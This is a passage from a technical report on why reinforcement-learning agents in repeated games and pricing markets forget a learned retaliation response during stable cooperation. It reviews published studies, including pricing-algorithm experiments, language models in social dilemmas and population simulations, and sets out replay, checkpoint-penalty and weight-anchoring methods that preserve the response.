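For an off-policy learner, the tester can put early punishment transitions back into the training batches. If interference erased retaliation, these should help restore it. If the partner was already a strong reciprocator when the transitions were collected, they would also show that forgiving earns more reward, so they shouldn't stop a loss that reward caused.

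Evidence from simulated parking suggests that keeping old data can help an agent retain a skill. In *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents trained on four parking tasks in sequence for 500,000 steps each. SAC, an off-policy algorithm with a buffer of 1 million transitions, kept its performance on earlier tasks while enough of their data remained in the buffer. PPO and a third algorithm, Drama, showed signs of forgetting after the tasks changed. The buffer is a plausible explanation, but the algorithms also differ in other ways, so changing the contents of one learner's buffer, as here, is a cleaner test.

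However, if the partner has changed, transitions from a time when it often defected may bring back retaliation that the agent had good reason to drop. Recovery therefore doesn't prove that the agent had forgotten anything.

### Speed of relearning

An agent that has stopped retaliating may relearn retaliation faster than an agent that never retaliated learns it. Comparing their learning speeds could show whether the earlier training left a trace, but the comparison needs careful controls.

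Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, tested this with a small language model and 576 invented facts. The model was trained on either the correct fact, the same names and answers without the link between them, or a wrong answer to the same question. After further training on unrelated facts, the model relearned the facts it had once known faster than those it had seen without the link, saving about 18% of the updates needed to learn a fact from scratch. Learning a wrong answer gave no advantage, so practice with the question doesn't seem to explain the result.

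The model had only partly forgotten these facts. When Zhou forced deeper forgetting, the model stopped working properly, so the experiment can't show what remains after a complete loss. Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) come closer to that case in *Lost but not erased*. They trained speech-recognition models on one language and then switched them to another. In their example, accuracy in the first language fell to 25.9%, compared with 25.4% for shuffled input instead of the real audio. Models with early exposure still relearned their first language 14% faster than models without it, and kept an advantage over models that had started with a related language.

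For retaliation, the matching controls would be an agent that had equal training but never learned to retaliate, and one that learned to forgive in the punishment state. All the agents should start from a similar q and train on the same punishment transitions, which must favour retaliation. For a policy-gradient learner, q(1 − q) is about 25 times as large at q = 0.5 as at q = 0.99, so an agent that starts at 0.5 would learn to retaliate faster whatever its history.

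Savings of 14% to 18% are easy to miss. If the standard deviation of the number of updates across runs is 20% of the mean, detecting an 18% difference with 80% probability takes about 20 runs per history.

An agent may be slow to retaliate again even if training didn't erase the response. *Beyond the Policy Gradient Theorem for Efficient Policy Updates in Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2022) found that recovery slows severely when updates for a situation get less weight, either because the learning rate falls or because the agent visits the situation less often. The tester should therefore keep the learning rate constant and give every agent the same number of punishment transitions.

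### Reading the results together

The table shows the expected result if each cause acts alone. "Falls" means r continues to decline, and "holds" means it stays near its starting value. The row for old data assumes that early episodes favoured retaliation, except under reward pressure, where the partner already reciprocated strongly.

| Comparison | Interference from cooperative updates | Reward for forgiving | New evidence about the partner |
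|---|---|---|---|
| Zero learning rate | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Partner frozen in its early form | Falls | Falls | Holds |
| No updates from punishment states | Falls | Holds | Holds |
| Tabular twin | Holds | Falls | Falls |
| Old punishment data restored | Holds or recovers | Falls | Holds or recovers |
| Relearning compared with matched controls | Probably faster | Probably faster | Probably faster |

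The evidence for interference is strongest when r falls without updates from punishment states but holds in the tabular twin. If r instead holds without those updates but falls in the twin, that suggests the change came from learning in the punishment states. The frozen partner then helps show whether the agent could have become more forgiving without a change in its partner. Relearning speed can't identify the cause, because an agent may keep traces of retaliation regardless of why it stopped retaliating.

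Some results won't fit any column. If r holds both in the twin and when updates from punishment states are skipped, one punishment state may be interfering with another. For example, an agent might learn to cooperate after mutual defection, and its network might extend that response to "I cooperated, my partner defected". Skipping only the updates that start from mutual defection would test this.

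Reward and new evidence can also be the same cause. With b = 2 and c = 1, an increase in the partner's r from 0.3 to 0.9 raises the net return on cooperation from −0.4 to 0.8. The agent becomes more forgiving both because its partner changed and because forgiving is now rewarded. Freezing the partner at its early behaviour would prevent the loss of retaliation, but it wouldn't make either description more correct.

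Interference in the partner's network may have caused the partner's change. If the partner forgets how to retaliate, the agent may respond sensibly to the partner's new behaviour. Testing only the agent would miss the original forgetting, so the full set of comparisons should cover both agents.

If several causes act together, r could fall in nearly every comparison. The size of each fall only roughly indicates how much each cause contributes, and the contributions needn't add up to the total loss. Interference can weaken the other causes, because a higher q leaves the agent fewer punishment episodes to learn from.

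## Compare with published multi-agent training runs

There seems to be no published training run in which agents learn to retaliate, lose the response during stable cooperation, and forgetting is shown to be the cause of that loss. Such a run could easily be missed because the relevant work appears in both economics and machine learning. Economists also usually assess collusion, as Meylahn and Schäfer point out, by how often algorithms reach high prices once learning has effectively stopped. Forgetting would happen while learning continues, so these assessments could miss it.

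The closest published match is a remark about pricing agents that keep punishing undercutting until their replay buffer fills. Most other studies test retaliation only after training, or measure how often agents cooperate but not how they respond to defection.

### Pricing agents and a full replay buffer

Frick trained 100 pairs of pricing agents for 50,000 periods with soft actor-critic, a method that keeps each agent's choices partly random. At five points in training, Frick forced one agent to make the most profitable one-period undercut, as Calvano and colleagues had done, and compared its profits over 100 periods with and without the undercut.

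At 10,000 periods, 41% of these undercuts were unprofitable. The share fell to 29% at 30,000 periods and rose to 36% at 50,000. This is weak evidence that the agents lost retaliation and then partly recovered it, because the first figure is a poor measure of retaliation. Prices at 10,000 periods were still close to the competitive level, where the most profitable undercut is almost the same as the price the agent already charges, so it gains or loses next to nothing whether or not the rival responds.

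The later rise may be chance, since the 95% intervals (23% to 36%, and 30% to 43%) overlap. The figures also pool all the agents at each checkpoint, so the share would stay the same if ten agents lost their retaliation between two checkpoints and ten others acquired it.

Frick also ran longer simulations and reports that agents that have learned to punish by period 50,000 tend not to forget it until the buffer is "completely filled with identical experiences". This suggests that some agents forgot after that, as replay-buffer drift would cause them to. But Frick gives no figures for the longer runs and doesn't separate forgetting from other causes, such as a change in the partner.

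The remark is plausible because the buffer holds 100,000 transitions. A run of 50,000 periods only half fills it and discards nothing. At the end of such a run, the first 10,000 periods still supply a fifth of the stored data, or about 26 transitions in each batch of 128. These periods include the early price competition, when agents often faced a rival with low prices. In a longer run, the last of them would leave the buffer at period 110,000, and everything from the first 50,000 periods would be gone by period 150,000. The main runs therefore stop well before this kind of forgetting could begin.

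"Identical" is probably an exaggeration, because the agents never stop varying their prices. If their prices are roughly normally distributed, Frick's target for randomness corresponds to a standard deviation of 4% to 5% of the price range. A full buffer would therefore still contain many small price changes but hardly any deep cuts.

Frick's code is public, so a direct test would be fairly easy. It would run the same agents to period 200,000 with buffers of 100,000 and 1,000,000 transitions, repeating the forced undercut along the way. If the agents with the larger buffer kept punishing after the others had stopped, the smaller buffer would be the likely cause of the forgetting.

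Frick found punishments, but their strength varied. In the pairs that passed the test, the rival punished an undercut by cutting its own price for one period, and both prices then climbed back gradually. When Frick repeated the undercut for five periods, 83% of the undercuts that had been unprofitable remained so, and the profitable ones gained only hundredths of a percent. About 20% of the simulations that failed the test also showed some punishment, but it was too weak to deter the undercut and didn't strengthen with more training.

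Frick also tried PPO, which is on-policy. It reached more than 80% of the possible gain from collusion in about 5,000 periods, compared with an average of about 30% for soft actor-critic after 50,000. But the PPO agents charged high prices whatever their rival did. Frick attributes this to on-policy methods generalising less well. An on-policy learner also loses its data on price cuts as soon as the cuts stop, so the agents might have learned to punish and then forgotten. Without earlier checkpoints, we can't tell whether they forgot or never learned.

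### Deep Q-learners that still cut their prices

*Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* (Banerjee, 2026) provides possible evidence against forgetting. Banerjee trained 100 pairs of deep Q-learners for 1,000,000 steps each and then switched off exploration. The average price was 1.65, between the competitive price of 1.47 and the monopoly price of 1.93.

Banerjee then made one seller cut its price by two or three steps on a 15-point price grid and hold it there for five periods. By the end of those periods, the other seller had lowered its own price by an average of 0.73 of a step with a two-step cut and 0.94 of a step with a three-step cut. Sellers also raised prices when a rival did, unlike the tabular learners that start price wars after a price rise. In a separate test that began from high prices, a three-step undercut was unprofitable.

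These agents trained for much longer than Frick's. Their buffers had replaced all the early data many times, so the agents could not have kept the response by replaying old price wars.

| | Frick | Banerjee |
|---|---|---|
| Learner | Soft actor-critic | Deep Q-learning |
| Steps per run | 50,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Buffer capacity | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Oldest data in the buffer at the end | Step 1 | About step 900,000 |
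| Exploration at the end | Small random variations in price | About 2.6% random moves |
| When the agents faced forced undercuts | Five points in training | After training |

However, Banerjee's agents never stopped seeing price cuts. Their exploration rate followed

ε = 0.01 + 0.89e^(−t/250,000),

where t is the number of steps so far. It averaged about 3% over the last 100,000 steps, which are the steps in the final buffer. Half of the six available moves undercut the rival's last price, so each agent's buffer held about 1,500 exploratory undercuts by its rival. That is roughly one in every batch of 64. In the earlier example of two agents that had nearly stopped exploring, a batch four times as large contained 0.026 punishment transitions on average.

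Even a much longer run would not remove these cuts, because ε never falls below 1%. The program also reset the price history every 250 periods, or 4,000 times per run, which took the agents out of their settled pattern of play.

The response to price cuts is harder to interpret because each available move sets the seller's price relative to its rival's last price, from four steps below it to three steps above. A seller that always chose the same move, such as "match", would lower its price by two steps after a two-step cut, even if its network ignored every input, unless it reached the end of the price grid. Banerjee's sellers lowered their prices by less than the full cut, so their learned behaviour seems to have weakened a response that a fixed move would have produced.

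A network could lose everything it had learned about price cuts and still appear to retaliate. This matters for studying forgetting, but not for working out whether a rival would profit from undercutting.

The input encoding may also have helped, because each of the 375 possible situations has its own input unit and so its own first-layer weights. Updates during high-price play can still interfere with the response to a price cut, but only through the biases and later layers.

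Banerjee's runs suggest that deep Q-learners can keep responding to price cuts if price cuts keep appearing in their training data. The runs provide much less evidence about agents that have stopped exploring. To test such agents, someone could continue training from the final checkpoints without exploration or resets, and let each seller choose its price directly.

### Replay and high prices

If old data preserve retaliation, agents with a replay buffer might collude more, but the results so far are mixed. Han found in 2021 that replay somewhat reduced collusion among Q-learners, and that deep Q-learners didn't collude with or without it, according to Dorner's *Algorithmic collusion: A critical review* (2021). Yet in experiments from the same year, which both Frick and Banerjee cite, Hettich found that deep Q-learners reached collusive prices faster than tabular ones. When Hettich forced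 one agent to cut its price, its rivals retaliated.

Deng, Schiffer and Bichler (2025), in *Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compared algorithms in three kinds of market. Tabular Q-learners tended to collude most, while deep Q-learning and PPO generally settled closer to competitive prices. Frick's PPO agents, by contrast, charged very high prices.

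One reason for the disagreement may be that replay keeps outdated data about the rival along with the old punishment episodes. Frick describes buffer size as a rough measure of how much the learner smooths over changes in the rival's behaviour. A large buffer could therefore preserve retaliation in agents that already have it, but make it harder for other agents to learn to cooperate.

The studies also differ in their markets, settings and training lengths, and most of these results concern prices, which are a poor guide to retaliation. Frick's PPO agents show this for high prices. Low prices aren't enough to show retaliation either, because an agent that always charges a low price doesn't reward its rival for cooperating. These results therefore can't show whether replay preserves retaliation. That would require varying the replay buffer and testing the same agents with forced undercuts.

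### Language models in repeated games

Research on language models comes closer in one respect, because it compares several checkpoints. *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 checkpoints from seven model families. Each family had a base model, a version trained on example answers, and a version trained further on preferences or rewards. Copies of each checkpoint played seven social dilemmas with one another for 200 rounds and could see either the last two rounds or the last forty.

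In a three-player donation game with forty visible rounds, base models cooperated about 54% of the time on average, compared with about 14% after training on examples and about 10% after the final training stage. Across six games with two possible actions, showing forty rounds instead of two lowered cooperation by about 1 percentage point in the base models, 8 points after training on examples and 11 points after the final stage.

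Training clearly changed how these models play, but they weren't trained in these games, so they had no long period of cooperation during which to forget retaliation. A lower cooperation rate is also ambiguous, because models would cooperate less with one another if they retaliated more or if they defected whatever their partners did. The drop with longer histories might even mean that the models keep punishing old defections for longer, which would be the opposite of lost retaliation.

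Liu and colleagues also gave different checkpoints identical records of past play and compared their next moves. They did this to study how models respond when told that the current round is the last. The same method would measure p and q at each checkpoint if the records differed only in the partner's last move.

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, took models that tend to cooperate and used ordinary reinforcement learning to train each one to maximise its own reward in repeated games. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma and two bargaining games, the models became greedy, and average rewards fell to the level of mutual greed. Cooperation disappeared, so these runs don't show retaliation fading while the cooperation rate stays stable.

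Piche and colleagues then used Advantage Alignment, an algorithm that takes the partner's rewards into account during training. An action's advantage is how much better it did than a baseline. The algorithm adds to each update a term that multiplies the partner's current advantage by a sum of the agent's own recent advantages. This term favours actions that hurt the partner if the agent has recently done badly, and actions that help the partner if the agent has done well. Models trained this way learned tit-for-tat.

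A new greedy learner also trained against a fixed copy of such a model and failed to exploit it. This is a demanding test, similar to the search for the best deviation. But because the copy no longer learns, the test can't show whether the agent would keep retaliating if it went on learning through a long period of cooperation.

The way Piche and colleagues calculate advantages might slow forgetting. They compare each game's return with the average return of other games that started from the same random seed. In the prisoner's dilemma, if both players cooperate throughout every game in the group, all the returns are equal and every advantage is zero. The extra term is also zero, so the games don't change the model's weights. Updates resume when a player defects in at least one game. This follows from the formula, but Piche and colleagues don't test whether it slows forgetting.

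### Training against older or different opponents

Piche and colleagues also keep a store of earlier versions of their agent. In each training game, the opponent comes from this store with a fixed probability and is otherwise the current agent. They do this because an agent that only plays its latest self may do well against recent versions but badly against older ones.

OpenAI took a similar precaution with OpenAI Five, a system that learned to play the team video game Dota 2. *OpenAI Five* (2018) reports that the system played 80% of its training games against its current self and 20% against past versions, to avoid "strategy collapse". Because Dota 2 is competitive, if one team forgets how to counter an attack, the other gains by using it, and the weakness soon shows up in the results. Two cooperating agents may go millions of steps without testing each other in this way. The 80/20 split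 shows that OpenAI took the loss of old responses seriously, but it does not indicate how often cooperating agents would lose theirs.

Training against different kinds of opponents can matter as much as training against older ones. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026), agents trained against a mixture of learning agents and simple tabular opponents came to cooperate in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, while those trained only with one other learning agent ended up defecting.

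The paper attributes this to agents' need to work out what kind of opponent they face. Agents that can do this adapt within a game, which lets a learning partner extort them by making cooperation worthwhile only on unequal terms. When two extorting agents meet, each pushes the other towards more cooperation.

The mixture would also keep supplying opponents that defect, so it could help agents retain a response to defection. But the comparison agents never trained with the mixture. A more informative experiment would remove the simple opponents after cooperation had stabilised and then test whether the agents still retaliated.

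### Exploitation and relearning

An agent that has stopped retaliating can lose a lot once its partner defects. In the earlier example with b = 2, c = 1 and q = 0.8, a permanent defector earns 1.6 per round. The agent's payoff falls from 1 to −0.8 per round, because it still cooperates in 80% of rounds, losing 1 each time, and gets nothing back.

Similarly, when Deng and colleagues paired pretrained tabular agents with deep learners in their pricing markets, the deep learners quickly outperformed the tabular agents. The comparison doesn't show whether the tabular agents had lost a response or never had a good one.

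The losses also give the agent the punishment episodes it was missing. In the earlier two-weight example, the agent drifted from near-perfect retaliation to q = 0.5 over about 293,000 updates. Suppose its partner now defects in every round. Each update lowers both weights by the same amount, so the log-odds of cooperating fall twice as fast after a defection as after cooperation. With the same learning rate and advantage size, the agent relearns retaliation about a hundred times faster than it lost it, with q back at 0.02 after about 3,100 updates and p still at 0.998.

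That is a favourable case. If the partner defects in only one round in a hundred, the agent needs about 310,000 rounds to go through the same number of punishment episodes. If the partner reciprocates the rest of the time, forgiving the defections may earn more than retaliating, so the agent might not relearn retaliation at all.

Relearning retaliation does not necessarily restore cooperation. Once the agent answers defection with defection, both players defect, and each can discover that the other would reciprocate only by cooperating by chance. Because each agent now rarely sees its partner cooperate, it gets little practice at reciprocating. If both agents forget how to reciprocate, they become unconditional defectors.

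An agent that recovers could later forget again. Lipton and colleagues' game-playing agents relapsed repeatedly, and two cooperating agents could go through the same cycle of forgetting, exploitation and relearning.

The pricing experiments that gave agents new partners differ in how easily cooperation returned. According to Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, Calvano and colleagues' agents needed tens of thousands of further periods to recover. Eschenbaum and colleagues' agents did not recover with further training. Neither experiment removed a learned response, so neither shows how quickly an agent recovers after forgetting one.

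### Recovery in simulated populations

Wolfe and Plotkin offer the clearest results on recovery. They simulate populations of learners that all play one another in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each learner adjusts its p and q in the direction that most increases its average payoff. The learning rate is either the same for all learners or varies between them.

Each simulation started with a population at generous tit-for-tat and moved a random share of the learners to other strategies, by random amounts and in random directions. No learner returned to the highest level of reciprocity in the 500 simulations with uniform learning rates, while every learner did in the 500 with variable rates.

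The uniform populations fail because generous tit-for-tat is exactly at the deterrence threshold, so if everyone becomes slightly more forgiving, each learner gains by cooperating less. It could lower either p or q, but defections are still rare, so p affects its payoff far more. In Wolfe and Plotkin's main setting, where learners cooperate in about 99.8% of rounds at generous tit-for-tat, the pressure on p is about 500 times as strong as on q. The learners therefore respond to lost retaliation mainly by lowering p to exploit one another, which lowers r further. Wolfe and Plotkin prove that a uniform population displaced in this way can't return, and in simulations it ends in unconditional defection.

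Slow learners prevent this. Their reciprocity falls only a little while the fast learners turn to defection. Once defection is common, cooperating after cooperation hardly affects anyone's payoff, so the pressure shifts from p to q. The slow learners stop forgiving but keep most of their reciprocity, so they play much like tit-for-tat. Cooperating with them earns more than defecting, and if there are enough of them, the rest of the population starts cooperating again.

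An experiment during the initial rise of cooperation supports this explanation. Wolfe and Plotkin waited until forgiveness had collapsed in a population with variable learning rates, then gave everyone the same low rate. The population still reached generous tit-for-tat. When they introduced variable rates into a uniform population at that stage, it still ended in defection. The outcome depended on how much reciprocity had survived the collapse.

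The simulations also show a milder form of exploitation and recovery. As average forgiveness approached the threshold in a population with variable rates, several learners began to cooperate less with cooperators. Most of the others became less forgiving in response, and nearly all the exploiters went back to full reciprocity. One kept switching between exploitation and reciprocity for much longer.

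Most training runs involve far fewer agents than the 2,500 in the main simulations, and small groups do worse. Wolfe and Plotkin got mixed results with ten learners across much of the range of payoffs and learning rates they tried. Adding random noise to the updates was enough to bring a large uniform population to something like generous tit-for-tat, but an isolated pair of noisy learners ended in mutual defection. Giving two agents different learning rates is therefore not a proven way to recover retaliation.

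The learners also have an advantage over neural networks, because they store p and q separately and have exact information about which change would raise their payoff. A slow learner with a neural network might lose its reciprocity along with its forgiveness, leaving nothing to restart cooperation.

### How evolution loses punishment

Biologists have studied a similar cycle in evolving populations. According to Wolfe and Plotkin, Nowak and Sigmund found that populations usually evolve towards unconditional defection, but that tit-for-tat occasionally opens the way for generous tit-for-tat, which resists defectors. Imhof and Nowak then added mutation, the random appearance of new strategies, and found that populations alternated indefinitely between cooperation and defection instead of staying at generous tit-for-tat.

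The neutral drift that Glynatsi and colleagues observed can end a cooperative phase by making unused punishment rare enough for defectors to spread.

The outcome looks like forgetting in a trained agent, but selection replaces individuals, whereas weight updates change how a single network responds. Those updates may also push the response in a consistent direction, while neutral drift would change it at random.

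Evolving populations and trained agents also recover retaliation differently. A few punishers may survive in an evolving population, and mutation can produce new ones even after the last has disappeared. Two agents in a training run have to learn retaliation again from their own losses, unless somebody saved their earlier checkpoints.

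## Preserve a retaliatory response that has been learned

Developers can restore lost retaliation by reverting to a checkpoint that passed the forced-deviation test, but further training may erase it again. They can protect the response with methods ranging from a simple change to the training schedule to direct limits on the network's weights.

### Stop training or lower the learning rate

The simplest protection is to stop updating the agent once it passes the test. This takes no extra effort, but the agent can't adapt to new partners, and a partner that keeps learning has plenty of time to find the best deviation against it.

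If the agent remembers only the last round, the developer can freeze just part of its behaviour. The agent uses the saved checkpoint after a defection and the network still in training otherwise, so q stays fixed while p can improve. With a longer memory, the developer has to decide which histories count as punishment states, and training can still change the response to any others.

A lower learning rate only delays the loss of retaliation. In the earlier two-weight example, the agent reached the deterrence threshold after about 293,000 updates. Cutting the learning rate to a tenth would raise this to about 2.9 million, but the agent would also relearn retaliation ten times more slowly once a partner exploited it.

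Decaying the learning rate can help only a little. *Remember and Forget for Experience Replay* (Novati and Koumoutsakos, 2019) divides the initial rate by 1 + At, where t is the number of steps and A is 5 × 10⁻⁷. With one update per step, this schedule would delay the agent in the example by only 8%, to about 316,000 updates.

### Keep a protected store of punishment transitions

An off-policy learner can keep punishment transitions in a protected store, a second buffer that holds only these transitions, so cooperative rounds can't push them out.

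1. Add every transition to the ordinary buffer.
2. If a transition starts in a punishment state, add it to the protected store too. When the store is full, replace its oldest entry.
3. Build each batch of 256 from 13 stored transitions and 243 ordinary ones.

Reserving 5% of the batch gives about 13 punishment transitions per update, however rare they become in play. The first-in-first-out buffer in the earlier example supplied 0.026 per update. If the partner defects on 0.01% of steps, completely refilling a store of 20,000 transitions takes about 200 million steps.

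A 5% share of stored transitions could be enough to stop interference. In the two-weight example, if the stored transitions favour retaliation as strongly as the cooperative ones favour cooperation, forgiveness rises from 0.02 to about 0.045 and then falls, instead of drifting to 0.5.

But the store preserves evidence about rewards, and that evidence may favour forgiveness, as the payoff gradient did for a partner that reciprocates strongly. Replaying it would then make the agent lose retaliation faster. Lipton and colleagues tried oversampling and it failed, which is another reason to keep testing the agent.

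A small store also makes the learner reuse the same transitions more often. Over a million updates, it draws each transition about 650 times if the store holds 20,000, but about 130,000 times if it holds 100. The network may memorise those 100 cases without learning a response that carries over to others.

### Evidence from event tables

In *Event Tables for Efficient Experience Replay*, Kompella, Walsh and colleagues (2022) tested a more general version of the protected store. The designer names important events, and each event gets its own first-in-first-out table of the steps leading up to it. Every batch draws a fixed share of its samples from each table.

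In one experiment, a deep Q-learner crossed a grid with spikes, lava and locked doors. It started every training episode in the same corner, but every 20 epochs Kompella and colleagues tested it from a nearby square. Across 30 runs, agents with uniform or prioritised replay learned to finish from the nearby square but lost the skill as training continued, while agents with event tables kept it. They suspect that the agents without event tables overfitted to routes that avoided the spikes near the start, and that a table of spike encounters kept the value estimates near those spikes accurate.

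They found a similar pattern in the racing simulator *Gran Turismo Sport*. As the agent improved, it rarely left the track, and with uniform replay it periodically forgot the penalty and started cutting corners. They reserved 1% of the buffer and 1% of each batch for episodes in which the car left the track and returned. After epoch 1,000, 88.9% of the tested policies incurred no penalties, compared with 74.7% under uniform replay. Average best lap times were about 0.15 seconds longer, on laps of nearly two minutes.

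This is good evidence that a small reserved share can protect a rarely used skill. But cutting corners still reduced those agents' reward, so the stored data favoured the behaviour the researchers wanted to keep.

One possible problem with copying the method directly into a repeated game is that an event table stores the steps before an event, so a table for "my partner defected" would leave out the agent's response in the next round. The racing table avoided this because its event, the car's return to the track, came after the mistake.

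Filling 5% of each batch with the steps before a defection could also mislead the agent. It would see cooperation end in a partner's defection far more often than it does in play, and would undervalue cooperating. Kompella and colleagues offer a correction for this kind of bias but warn that it may slow learning. The three-step procedure above avoids the problem because it selects transitions by where they start, not by what happens next.

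Event tables need only modest extra memory because they can hold pointers to data in the main buffer, provided the program keeps those data after the main buffer would have dropped them. Kompella and colleagues advise capping all event tables together at about 30% of the total, in case the designer chose the events badly.

### What to put in the store

A developer who doesn't want to label punishment states can use a general rule to choose which experiences to keep. Isele and Cosgun compared such rules on a driving agent that trained at five intersections in turn, with 10,000 experiences at each. The agent forgot when it used an ordinary buffer of 1,000 experiences. It also forgot when they added a long-term store that favoured either surprising transitions or those with large rewards or penalties.

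They suggest that surprise failed because it picks out what the agent hasn't learned yet. Discarding well-predicted punishment transitions carries the same risk.

Keeping a representative sample of past experiences prevented forgetting, and so did keeping experiences that covered situations evenly. When an agent had 2,000 right-turn experiences followed by 25,000 at a six-lane crossing, even coverage worked better for the briefly trained right-turn task because it kept more of the early examples. Each of these driving results comes from only three trials.

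Isele and Cosgun also kept a small buffer of recent experience, because agents trained only from the long-term store did somewhat worse.

In *Look Before You Leap*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021) split a robot controller's buffer into safe and unsafe experiences to prevent forgetting. The main method they compared theirs against used the same split, so the comparison can't show whether the split helped.

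### Restart from situations that went wrong

An on-policy learner can't train on old transitions, but it can revisit the situations where they occurred. Ferguson and Law (2018), in *Learning Robust and Adaptive Real-World Continuous Control Using Simulation and Transfer Learning*, tried this with a simulated car that still crashed periodically after hundreds of millions of steps. Whenever an episode ended in a negative reward, they saved its starting state. Later episodes began from one of these saved states with a fixed probability.

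The restarts changed the agent's value estimates and made it drive more cautiously, but its average reward didn't improve. Ferguson and Law don't report separate crash rates, so the agent may have crashed less often but lost reward by driving cautiously.

In a repeated game with one round of memory, the program can start some games as if the agent had cooperated and the partner had defected. About 100 such starts in a batch of 2,048 collected steps would make punishment states roughly 5% of the data. Unlike stored experience, these restarts show how the current partner behaves. If that partner rewards forgiveness, the restarts will train the agent to forgive.

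### Penalise departures from a tested checkpoint

To keep retaliation whether or not it pays, a developer can train the agent to copy an earlier checkpoint's actions in punishment states. The loss becomes

L = L_RL + λ × average KL(π₀(·|s) ‖ π(·|s)).

L_RL is the ordinary training loss, and the average runs over stored punishment states s. The KL divergence measures how far the current agent's action probabilities, π, differ from the checkpoint's, π₀. If q₀ is the checkpoint's forgiveness, the penalty pulls the log-odds of forgiving down with strength λ(q − q₀).

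The penalty weight λ has to be large enough to outweigh any reward for forgiving. Suppose q₀ is 0.02 and forgiving now earns 0.8 more than retaliating. A policy-gradient learner then pushes up the log-odds of forgiving with strength 0.8q(1 − q). If the same states supply both the reward and penalty terms, q settles where the two balance.

| Penalty weight λ | Forgiveness q settles at |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.70 |
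| 0.5 | 0.41 |
| 1 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.03 |

With b = 2, c = 1 and p near 1, the agent still deters defection at λ = 0.5 but not at 0.25. These figures leave out interference from cooperative rounds, so a real run may need a larger λ.

The penalty can also rebuild a response that has already disappeared. At q = 0.99, the factor q(1 − q) in a policy-gradient update is only about 0.01, while the penalty still has a strength of 0.97λ.

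*Experience Replay for Continual Learning* (2018) uses this kind of penalty in a method called CLEAR. Half of the training data is new and half is replayed, though performance didn't seem very sensitive to the ratio. On the replayed half, CLEAR pulls the agent's action probabilities and value estimates towards what they were when it originally played.

For retaliation, a tested checkpoint is a safer target than the recorded probabilities, which may date from before the agent learned to retaliate. If the partner has changed, dropping the value term also makes sense, because the old estimates describe what the agent could earn from the earlier partner.

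The penalty requires one extra pass through the network for each penalised state, and an agent with one round of memory has so few of these states that a small store is enough. With longer histories, the network may still forget how to respond in states that the store doesn't cover. The penalty also preserves the checkpoint's mistakes. The best evidence that such a penalty can work is still the NetHack result of Wołczyk and colleagues.

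Novati and Koumoutsakos combine a similar pull towards past behaviour with a rule that could stop an agent learning from the rewards in old punishment data. Their learner ignores the reward information in a transition if the current probability of the stored action is more than c times its old probability, or less than 1/c of it. c starts at 5 and falls towards 1. If an agent used to retaliate with probability 0.98, its stored retaliations would stop providing reward information once its probability of retaliating fell below about 0.2 at c = 5, or 0.33 at c = 3. Those transitions would still pull the agent towards its past behaviour until they left the buffer.

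### Anchor important weights

Elastic weight consolidation limits changes to the weights themselves. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, compare it to attaching a spring to each weight, with stiffer springs on the weights that matter most to the old task. The loss is

L = L_new + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)².

L_new is the loss on current data, θᵢ is a weight's current value and θᵢ* is its value at the checkpoint. Fᵢ, the Fisher information, estimates how much the weight matters. To protect retaliation, we compute Fᵢ by taking the squared gradient of the log-probability of the agent's action and averaging it over punishment states. A modest sample may be enough, since *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) found that 200 examples gave a reasonably stable estimate for image classifiers. The method stores two extra numbers per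 weight, θᵢ* and Fᵢ.

In the two-weight example, both weights have F = 0.0177 at the starting checkpoint. If cooperating has an advantage of 1 over defecting, w₀ rises from 4 to about 7.4 with λ = 0.01, and q reaches 0.35. With λ = 0.38, w₀ rises only to about 5, and q is about 0.05.

The penalty can also block harmless changes. Raising w₀ and lowering w₁ by the same amount would make the agent more cooperative after cooperation without changing q, but the penalty treats each weight separately and resists both changes. It is also weak for very confident responses, because F is nearly 180 times smaller at q = 0.0001 than at q = 0.02, although an agent at q = 0.0001 can drift further before it stops deterring defection.

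Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained a single deep Q-network on ten Atari games in random order, returning to earlier games. They scored each game from 0 for random play to 1 for human level, so the maximum total was 10. The total stayed below 1 with ordinary training, but agents trained with elastic weight consolidation learned to play several games.

The agents had other help, including a module that recognised the current game, a separate short-term buffer for each game and a few game-specific parameters. Kirkpatrick and colleagues also protected what an agent had learned from a game only after 20 million frames of experience with it. Retaliation may last much less time than that, and nothing marks when training moves on to cooperation, so the developer has to choose the checkpoint by testing.

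*Towards continual task learning in artificial neural networks* (2021) notes that the original derivation of the anchoring method covers only two tasks, and that Huszár has questioned its use for more. Using a single anchor at a retaliating checkpoint, rather than a new one at every checkpoint, avoids this problem.

### When stored data describe an earlier partner

When several agents are learning, old punishment transitions record how a partner used to behave. Foerster, Nardelli and colleagues (2017) point out in *Stabilising Experience Replay for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that ordinary replay makes an agent learn a best response to all its partners' past policies at once.

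Foerster and colleagues trained teams of three or five agents, each controlling one soldier in the video game StarCraft. Agents with replay did better than those without it, even when the replayed data was outdated. The researchers explain that agents without replay overfitted to their usual behaviour as they explored less. When these agents did explore, they relied on value estimates that were old or had been distorted by updates for other states. Discarding all old data is therefore a poor solution.

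One remedy Foerster and colleagues tested weights each transition by the partners' current probability of taking their recorded actions, divided by the probability when the transition was recorded. Suppose that after defecting on the agent, an early partner defected again with probability 0.9, and the current partner does so with probability 0.05. An old transition in which the partner defected again gets a weight of about 0.06, and one in which it cooperated gets 9.5. Foerster and colleagues capped the weights at 2 to limit random variation. With that cap, the estimate from the old data of how often the current partner cooperates after defecting would be 80% instead of 95%.

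Their other remedy adds the training iteration and the exploration rate to the agent's input as a "fingerprint", so that the network can distinguish old data from new. The fingerprint greatly improved networks without memory, while the weighting helped only slightly. In the three-soldier game, neither remedy helped networks with memory, which could already infer the stage of training from how their teammates moved.

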